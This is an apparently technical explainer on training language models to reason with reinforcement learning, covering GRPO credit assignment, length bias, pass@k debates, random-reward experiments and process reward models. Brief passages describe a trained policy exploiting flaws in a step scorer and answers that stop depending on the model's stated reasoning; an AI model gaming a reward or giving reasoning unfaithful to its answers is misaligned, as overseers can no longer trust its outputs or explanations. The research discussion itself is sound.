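Some of the gain in helpfulness may come from the choice of judge. Both tests use a language model to compare responses, and DeepSeek generated its preference data with ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the training signal and the test probably reward some of the same qualities. Votes by people are better evidence. A week after R1's release, it shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models, in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

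### Which steps earned the reward

GRPO does not solve the credit assignment problem, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. As Mishra and colleagues put it, irrelevant preamble and filler get the same reinforcement as the one step that made the difference.

The table shows the model's chance of success after each part of the earlier response about the primes below 20, including the digression into the history of number theory. These chances are invented, as is the assumption that the model gets this question right 60% of the time. The last column leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

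| Part of the response | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Change in that chance | Credit for each token under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the primes | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Digresses | 0.70 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Adds the primes | 0.95 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Writes 77 in the box | 1.00 | +0.05 | +0.40 |

The changes in the third column add up to 0.40, the difference between the reward of 1 and the starting chance of 0.60. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that the changes add up this way for any response, so the advantage is the sum of every step's contribution. GRPO gives this whole sum to every token. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes the part that belongs to other tokens as noise. All 0.40 is noise for the digression, while the addition receives its own contribution of 0.25 plus 0.15 of noise.

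Noise of this kind averages out over enough responses. Suppose the model digresses in half of its responses and is right 60% of the time whether it digresses or not. A digression gets +0.4 in a right response and −0.6 in a wrong one, so its average credit is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Now suppose that a quarter of the responses include a step that checks the list of primes, and that these are right 90% of the time, against 50% for the others. The average credit for checking is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3. With enough samples, training makes checking more likely without making digressions more or less likely. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* shows more generally that, in large groups, the average GRPO update has the same direction as one from a method that estimates the value of every partial response, apart from a scaling factor for each question.

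In a real group of 16, chance plays a larger role. If eight responses digress and six of those happen to be right, against four of the other eight, the mean reward is 0.625 and the digressions get an average credit of +0.125 by chance. The next time the model trains on the question, the sign may be reversed. This random credit slows learning, and the problem gets worse as chains grow, because each token then receives the noise of thousands of others.

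Mishra and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that GRPO is poorly suited to learning which step of a chain matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight responses, and found that the responses' contributions to the update lay mostly along about two directions, whatever the group size. But the model still learned faster with larger groups. And even if each group provides limited information, the model could still learn the right steps over thousands of groups, so I think their measurement is better evidence that GRPO learns which steps matter inefficiently than that it can't learn this at all.

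A digression that doesn't affect the chance of a right answer gets zero credit on average, so the reward doesn't train the model to remove it. For anyone who wants concise chains, this is a worse problem than noise in the credit. Training steadily discourages only steps that lower the chance of a right answer.

One remedy is to estimate how promising the response looks at each point and reward improvements. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to make these estimates. This value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it greatly increases the memory and computation needed. DeepSeek also doubts that the value model can predict well for long chains, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written.

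DeepSeek's comparison of the two algorithms partly supports this. DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter coding model on MATH problems with both PPO and GRPO. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a setting called λ was at its default of 0.95, but nearly caught up when DeepSeek raised λ to 1. At 1, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that token. Lower settings rely more on how the predictions change from token to token, so the finer estimates of credit hurt performance on this task. DeepSeek tested only one model on one set of problems, and a better value model might have given a different result. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists later attempts at something between token-level and whole-response credit, including SPO, which divides each response into segments and gives each segment its own advantage.

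On questions where a vague argument gets the right answer nearly as often as a careful derivation, the reward barely favours the derivation. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* reports that more constrained versions of its tasks, in which informative steps mattered more to success, shifted the model towards derivation and helped it with unfamiliar problems.

### The chain and the answer

An outcome reward can raise accuracy without improving the chain at all. The reason lies in the formula for the update. As in the opening section, the probability of writing chain z and then answer a is p(z|q) p(a|q,z). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the update for one response has two parts:

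reward × [ ∇ log p(z|q) + ∇ log p(a|q,z) ]

Zhou and colleagues write the R1-Zero update in two parts. The first makes the chain of intermediate steps more probable, and the second makes the answer more probable after that chain. Both are multiplied by the same number, which depends only on whether the answer was right. GRPO uses the advantage as this multiplier in place of the reward.

In the cafeteria problem, the right answer is 9. Suppose the model writes "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 10" and then answers 9. The checking program returns 1. The first part of the update makes the faulty sum more probable, and the second makes "9" more probable after a chain that ends in 10. Since nothing in the chain leads to 9, the update trains the model to get the answer directly from the question and ignore its own reasoning.

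This won't happen often on a problem that the model can solve only by working through it, but on an easier problem it can become the main way that accuracy improves. In the opening section's invented example, a better mix of chains raised accuracy from 55% to about 77%. Suppose instead that the model learns to answer directly from the question and is right 90% of the time after any chain. Accuracy rises to 90%, but the mix of chains stays the same. Further training then does little to improve the mix, because useful chains no longer do better than misleading ones and the average advantage of each kind is zero.

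How much each part contributes therefore depends on the questions. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and few of the problems can be solved by guessing, so most of R1-Zero's gain on that exam probably came from better chains. The answer part can contribute more on multiple-choice questions and short puzzles. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome rewards on 40 tasks from a collection of generated puzzles. On 19 of the tasks, the model's answers depended less on its chains after training. Where that dependence ended up low, training the model to answer without a chain produced similar gains in accuracy.

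### A correction for response length

Researchers have since changed several details of GRPO. One correction concerns the length of responses and has a direct bearing on idle text.

*DeepSeek-R1* prints the objective for whole responses, as above. A common alternative, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the formula for R1, computes the clipped term for each token, adds these up and divides by the number of tokens in the response. Because of this division, each response has a fixed amount of credit or blame to spread over its tokens, however many there are.

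A wrong response in the worked example has an advantage of −0.58, which is divided evenly among its tokens. Each token gets a push of −0.00058 if the response has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.000058 if it has 10,000. Long wrong responses are therefore discouraged less per token than short ones, so on questions the model usually fails, padding a response reduces the penalty on each token. Among right responses, short ones are encouraged more per token.

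In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by the response's own length. Every token then gets the full advantage of its response, regardless of length. Zhou and colleagues adopted this treatment of length, and *VeriGate* uses Dr. GRPO as one of its baselines. The correction removes an accidental incentive to write long wrong answers, but every token within a response still gets the same credit.

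If DeepSeek's code matched its published formula, this bias was absent from the R1-Zero run and can't explain that model's very long chains.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI disclosed little about o1's training beyond its use of reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company rewarded only final answers, scored the steps too, or combined several signals. DeepSeek's R1 paper, published four months later, showed that a reward for final answers was enough to reach similar scores, but not that OpenAI had used the same method. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1.

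For its next major generation, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek instead starts by training a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics, programming or following instructions. Each expert goes through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, with reward models suited to that domain's criteria for success. A single model then learns from all the experts.

| Training run | Source of the reward | Further training signals |
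|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rules for accuracy and format | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same rules and a language score; reward models for general requests in the last 400 steps | Two rounds of supervised fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Reward models suited to each domain | Supervised fine-tuning of each expert, then distillation into one model |

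DeepSeek may still use rules for mathematics and code, even though the V4 report uses the phrase "reward models". *DeepSeek-R1* calls its rule-based checks a reward model in one place.

Reports on small research runs often give more detail than those from large developers. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* lists its complete GRPO settings, which show how widely the settings for one algorithm can vary. The run used eight responses per question, at most 256 tokens per response, a drift penalty with β at 0.1 (a hundred times DeepSeek's value) and clip limits of 0.2 downwards and 0.28 upwards. Results from a run with such short responses and such a strong drift penalty may not carry over to chains of 30,000 tokens.

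V4's final stage also changes how individual tokens are given credit. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own responses and the experts act as teachers. The training minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is high when the student favours tokens to which a teacher assigns low probability. The student therefore gets a separate signal for each token, whereas GRPO would give it one score for the whole response. But the experts were trained with GRPO, so the student can inherit any useless habits they learned there along with their skill.

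## What rewarding the final answer changes in the reasoning

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and formatting, not for long chains of thought or for checking its work. The model's chains of thought still grew steadily longer, and it checked its work, retried and changed its approach more often.

DeepSeek tracked how the model's reasoning changed during training by counting ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Three people chose the words. The model's use of them rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became far more common after step 8,000. In one example from *DeepSeek-R1*, an intermediate version of the model is partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I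 can flag here" and goes back over its steps.

These counts are a rough measure because the list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any text, and because a longer response will contain more of every word. Li and colleagues' experiment with deleted steps also showed that frequent use of "wait" doesn't prove that the checking helps.

### The reward, the length limit and the base model

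The reward probably caused the steady growth in chain length, because a longer chain gives the model more chances to find the right answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts and can reliably tell whether an attempt worked. A chain with one attempt earns the reward 10% of the time, while a chain with up to ten attempts earns it 65% of the time. GRPO then makes the longer chain more probable, including the words that lead from a failed attempt to the next one.

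DeepSeek attributes the jump at step 8,200 to a different cause, the doubling of the length limit. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer can't earn the accuracy reward, so the old limit had penalized the longest chains. The surge in "wait" came at about the same time, so the higher limit may partly explain that too.

The base model, V3-Base, also contributed. It had been trained on large amounts of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek found that some web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concludes that V3-Base had already seen many examples of written reasoning, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

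To test the method on a model that could not have seen o1's output, DeepSeek used Qwen2-Math-7B, released a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions. The gain therefore did not depend on exposure to o1, though the score was far below R1-Zero's 77.9%. In DeepSeek's early experiments, two other small models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. In those experiments, only models with 32 billion parameters or more showed clear gains.

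### Solving a problem in many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether this training produces useful chains of reasoning that the base model would practically never write, or only makes the model more reliable by shifting probability among chains that the base model already writes.

Much of the dispute relies on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

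pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Accuracy usually means pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving six and no chance of solving the other four. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but its pass@64 falls from 96% to 60%.

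In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Across mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models did better than the originals with one attempt per problem but worse with many. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts per problem.

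The table shows the percentage of problems the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved over one GRPO run. Yue and colleagues trained it on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
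| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps gave most of the improvement on new problems and lowered the score at 256 attempts by less than one point. After that, accuracy on the training problems rose by another 16 points, but accuracy on new problems rose by only 3, and the drop at 256 attempts grew to 5 points. Much of the narrowing therefore happened while the model was learning little that carried over to new problems.

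The trained models also solved few problems that the originals could not. On the 2024 AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23, including all but one of those 20.

With enough attempts, a model can guess the right answer. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would include it 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the chains for the hardest problems that each model solved. For the original model, they found at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K and for five of six on the AIME, leaving out one unclear case. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

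Even people who read the chains can miss errors. One AIME chain, chosen by hand from 2,048 samples and printed as correct, works out how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and the model reaches the right answer, 73. In the same chain, the model twice detects a problem and starts again, so this base model was already checking and retrying without any reinforcement learning.

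By contrast, a Qwen model trained on chains from R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tested.

### Sharpening and discovery

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that both sides can be right under different training conditions. When the set of questions is narrow, the reward is 0 or 1, and the limit is below about 8,000 tokens, a model can raise its reward just by repeating whatever already succeeds, which they call sharpening. Each success makes the same kind of response more likely, so the model explores less and less.

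In their account, discovery comes from chaining skills. Models are often better at checking an answer than at finding one. If the length limit leaves enough room, reinforcement learning can reward a model for generating, checking and revising an answer many times in one chain. The base model already has each skill but may hardly ever combine them at such length. Suppose it continues after a failed attempt only 20% of the time. It would then continue through nine failures to a tenth attempt about once in two million chains.

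A change like this can fail to show up in pass@k. In the example with a 10% chance per attempt, the base model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 short chains. A trained model that solves it in one long chain would add nothing to pass@256, even though the base model almost never writes that chain.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how a model can also become able to solve new problems by getting better at familiar steps, without learning any new kind of step. If a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about twice in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the whole solution succeeds 21% of the time.

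ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged training, argued that longer runs can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives this view some support. It tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during standard training, including on a benchmark outside the training data, but the model lost the ability to solve other problems, which increasingly offset the gain. Chance may account for some of the newly solvable problems. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and about a 40% chance of solving it in a fresh set of 256 without any training. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result of a second experiment, in which training on only the hardest group of problems raised overall pass@256 on difficult benchmarks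 above the base model's.

For easier problems, the evidence favours sharpening. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts were correct. Short training mainly improved formatting, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

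Studies of the models' internal activity also give mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning at the start of reinforcement learning and a clear one at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training changed what the model wrote without reshaping how it represented arithmetic errors internally. These findings are compatible because the papers examined different things, and neither shows whether the model can solve problems it could not solve before.

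### The habits a base model needs

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much this matters using Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They looked for four habits in the models' chains:

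- **Verification:** checking a result, such as whether a sum has reached the target.
- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- **Setting subgoals:** breaking the problem into smaller parts.
- **Working backwards:** starting from the target, for example by looking for a number that divides it.

A Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had shown all four habits more often than Llama, and its score rose as it began to verify and backtrack more.

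Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed the habits. After this preparation, the same reinforcement learning brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well. Llama stayed at about 30–35% when the chains used to prepare it were empty or filled with placeholder text, so extra length alone did not help.

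In the version of Llama prepared with all four habits, rewarding the final answer also strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. This suits Countdown, where a player can get far by trying combinations and checking them, but a different task might favour other habits. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another. Someone counting reflective words would record this as less checking, even though the model was still searching.

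The experiment is good evidence that a model's starting habits affect how much it gains, at least for small models on this puzzle. It also shows that developers can supply missing habits. In a further test, Llama also matched Qwen after more pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for these habits.

### Random and wrong rewards

If a base model already has useful habits, even a poor reward might bring them out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using several kinds of reward. The table shows the gains on MATH-500.

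| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The effect mostly disappeared on newer problems and other models. On the 2025 AIME, held after the models' training data ended, rewarding right answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models generally improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

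Rewards assigned by coin toss give every response an expected advantage of zero, so the improvement needs another explanation. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clip function. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, but the incentive to reduce its probability stops at the lower limit of 0.72. Random rewards can therefore push high-probability tokens up more freely than down, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

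For this Qwen model, that included writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to about 90% or more. At those accuracies, an increase from 65% to 90% would add only about 8 points, and a complete switch to code would add 11 or 12. The shift to code can therefore explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless the responses with code also became more accurate.

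Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found another likely cause. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems on a benchmark from May 2025, which strongly suggests that MATH-500 was in its training data. The researchers then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards gave steady gains, even beyond what they had treated as the original model's ceiling. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

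Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from the prompt format. The original Qwen model scored much higher without the standard chat template, and Wu and colleagues found that training largely brought its score back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose that in such experiments a trained model should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples.

Memorized test problems can't explain every gain from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw such gains on synthetic problems, using OLMo-2 models saved at different points in their original training. They trained two of these models on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. The earlier model came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one had begun a stage with more carefully selected data. With responses written by the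 later model, the earlier model gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The difference must come from the models, since the responses and rewards were identical.

Their most striking result, a run using the earlier model's responses that raised the later model's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, needs more caution. The average gain over all 16 runs was only 4.5 points, and the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. Identifying the successful run also requires knowing the right answers, which the random reward was meant to exclude.

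*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the question as still open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clip settings. The explanations can also all be partly true, since in the same run a model may remember some test problems, recover from an unsuitable prompt format and use a helpful style more often.

### What the evidence supports

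Yue and colleagues have good evidence that several hundred steps of this training mainly make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Their stronger claim, that the base model already contains all the reasoning the trained model uses, has less support. Getting a right answer at least once in 256 attempts doesn't show that the base model would write the same chain. They also found that the trained model's chains were highly probable under the base model, but they tested this on only two AIME problems.

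The opposing evidence shows that training can help a model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, especially those that require many steps. It doesn't show that the model has invented a method unknown to the base model, since carrying out familiar steps more reliably or in longer sequences could produce the same result. The results from Yue and colleagues don't settle what happened in R1-Zero, which trained for 23 times as many training steps as their run in the table, with a length limit at least four times as long.

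A higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen model is weak evidence that a new reward teaches reasoning, because experiments show that random rewards can produce most of the same gain. A convincing test would include a random reward for comparison, a model from another family, and problems written after the models' training data ended.

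## Scoring each step of the reasoning

An outcome reward gives every token of a successful response the same credit, whether or not that token helped solve the problem. Process rewards are meant to fix this by scoring each step separately. They usually come from a process reward model, a separate language model that takes the question and the solution so far and outputs a score for the latest step. Some methods instead calculate a step's reward from the policy's own probabilities.

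To build a process reward model, a developer splits many sample solutions into steps, labels each step, and trains the model to predict the labels. The developer can then use the model to rank finished responses. For example, the policy might write 256 solutions to a question, and a program submits the one with the best scores. The developer can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the policy learns to write steps that score well.

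A scorer's flaws matter much more in training than in ranking. In ranking, the solutions come from a model that has not adapted to the scorer, so a flaw matters only if one of the samples triggers it. In training, every response that triggers the flaw earns a reward and becomes more probable. A scorer that ranks well can therefore still give poor rewards, and results for one use are weak evidence about the other.

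### Human labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of human labels. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 to write each step of a solution on its own line, then had people judge the steps. The labellers produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. They knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first wrong step.

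Most of the solutions the labellers saw had wrong final answers but high scores from the latest version of the scorer. Such a solution must contain at least one step that was scored wrongly, so labelling it improves the scorer more than labelling an obvious failure. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

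The trained scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and forty give 0.45. A single step at 0.3 brings the solution's score below 0.3.

The scorer chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH collection, given 1,860 solutions to each problem. Lightman and colleagues also tested it on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question. It chose a right answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether a solution's final answer is right, and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

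This comparison is not quite fair, because the outcome model had learned from a different and much larger set of solutions. In a better-controlled test with small models, both kinds of scorer learned from the same solutions, and the large step scorer supplied the labels instead of humans. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Uesato and colleagues had found in 2022 that the two kinds of label gave similar accuracy on school-level word problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to the amount of labelling, since in their data a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

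All of this is evidence about ranking. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions.

The instructions to the labellers also distinguished correctness from usefulness. A step was "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and "positive" if it also made progress towards the solution. In an early phase, the labellers judged several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a positive candidate or, if there was none, from a neutral one. These solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were correct but made no progress.

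The best way of ranking solutions nevertheless counted neutral steps as correct, so the final score did not distinguish between the two. This does little harm in ranking, because a solution that makes no progress does not reach the right answer. In training, rewarding correct but useless steps would encourage the model to write more of them.

### Labels from sampled continuations

People are slow and expensive labellers, especially for difficult mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically instead. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate this, a model called the completer writes several continuations from the end of the step, eight in the main dataset, and a program checks their final answers. The "hard" label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, while the "soft" label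 is the share that do.

The soft label estimates p(right answer | question, steps so far), the quantity the opening section used to compare whole chains. It measures how promising the solution is at that point, so a true statement can have a low value if it leads the completer to wrong answers.

The table applies these labels to an invented solution to the question about the primes below 20. Before the first step, 4 of 8 continuations succeed. The last column gives the change in the success rate.

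| Step | Successful continuations | Human judgement | Hard label | Soft label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the primes | 6 of 8 | Correct | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Restates that the question asks for their sum | 6 of 8 | Correct | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Adds them and gets 75 | 1 of 8 | Wrong | 1 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Checks the sum and corrects it to 77 | 8 of 8 | Not labelled | 1 | 1 | +0.875 |

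The hard label marks the third step as correct despite its mistake, because one continuation corrected the mistake and reached the right answer. This happens more often as the number of continuations grows. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of recovering, at least one of four will recover 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they compared hard labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from school-level problems. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, 86% of the hard labels matched their judgements. When they sampled more continuations, agreement fell for hard labels but kept improving for soft labels. Scorers trained on the two kinds of label still performed about equally well.

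The labels also depend on the completer. Larger completers produced better labels, and a completer that had not seen the test questions in training produced noticeably worse labels. A step may get a low score only because that particular model could not build on it.

When ranking 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the scorer chose a right answer for 44.5% of the MATH test problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for picking the most common answer. It also beat a scorer trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. However, the automatically labeled set was four times as large and its solutions came from models more like the ones in the test, so the result does not show that automatic labels are better than human ones.

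In one example, an outcome model scored a wrong solution to an arithmetic sequence problem at 0.84 and a correct one at 0.73. The wrong solution takes 18 as the first term but gives the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. The step scorer gave that line 0.53 and ranked the correct solution higher.

Wang, Li and colleagues also used their scorer in training, with a version of PPO that gives a reward at the end of each step. The table shows the percentage of questions Mistral-7B answered correctly.

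| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| PPO with an outcome reward model | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with step scores | 84.1 | 33.0 |

This is evidence that step scores can help in training, but the comparison leaves out the most important alternative, an outcome reward from a program that checks the answer. The outcome reward in the second row came from a learned model that estimated whether the answer was right. The experiments also used sequences of at most 512 tokens, far shorter than R1-Zero's responses became.

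After reinforcement learning, ranking the model's answers by step scores no longer beat choosing the most common answer. Before the training, ranking was correct on 37.3% of the MATH test problems and the most common answer on 35.1%. Afterwards, the figures were 41.1% and 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the original scorer was no longer good enough for the improved model.

### Progress

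The second step in the primes example shows that both human and continuation-based labels can favour a step that makes no progress. The step restates the question, and 6 of 8 continuations succeed both before and after it. A labeller who judges correctness approves it, and its hard label is positive. Its soft label is 0.75, but only because the success rate was already 0.75 before the step.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed rewarding the change in the chance of success instead:

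progress of step t = V(after step t) − V(before step t)

V is the probability that a continuation from that point reaches the right answer. For the restatement, progress is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Of the labels discussed so far, progress comes closest to relevance in the sense of making the right answer more likely. It is also harder for a model to exploit by making errors in order to correct them. In the table, the wrong sum scores −0.625 and the correction scores 0.875, for a total of 0.25, the same as adding the primes correctly straight away.

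This more precise scoring is also noisy. If the true chance of success is 75% both before and after a step, two separate sets of eight continuations will have the same number of successes only about 23% of the time, so a useless step will usually appear to have helped or hurt. Sampling more continuations reduces the noise but takes more compute. Training a model to predict V also helps, because it averages over many similar steps.

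Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues use a different model, which they call the prover, to write the continuations. If the policy itself wrote them, the changes would add up to its ordinary advantage on the question (see the section on outcome rewards), and the step rewards would mainly reduce noise. A separate prover can add information if it is neither too strong nor too weak for the problem. A prover that solves the problem from any starting point makes every step look worthless, and so does one that always fails.

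They reported that ranking partial solutions by progress during a search was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by more than 6%, and the policy needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. As in *Math-Shepherd*, the baseline was a learned outcome model.

A developer can also include usefulness in the labelling instructions. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains a scorer on labels from GPT-4o mini. A step is "good" if it is correct and contributes to the solution, "okay" if it is correct but redundant or makes little progress, and "bad" if it is wrong, illogical or irrelevant. Under these rules, about 25% of the chains previously counted as entirely correct contained a bad step. The scorer compares each step only with the question and the step before it, so it focuses on whether the step follows from the previous one but cannot account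 for any dependence on earlier steps.

Using this scorer to weight votes among 128 solutions raised accuracy in subjects such as law and history by an average of 6.5% over a plain majority vote. An earlier scorer, trained on the same solutions with the original labels, raised it by 2.2% but did slightly better in mathematics. The tests covered only ranking, so they do not show whether a policy trained on these labels would write fewer irrelevant steps.

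### Conditional Reward Modeling

An ordinary process reward model classifies each step separately. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that such a model may score later steps highly even when the first step was wrong. The step scores then have no fixed relation to the chance that the answer is right.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build that relation into the scorer. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, estimates for each step t the probability h(t) that this step puts the solution beyond repair, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the solution is still sound after step t is then

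S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the rewards for all the steps add up to log S(T), where T is the last step and S(T) is the estimated probability that the final answer is right.

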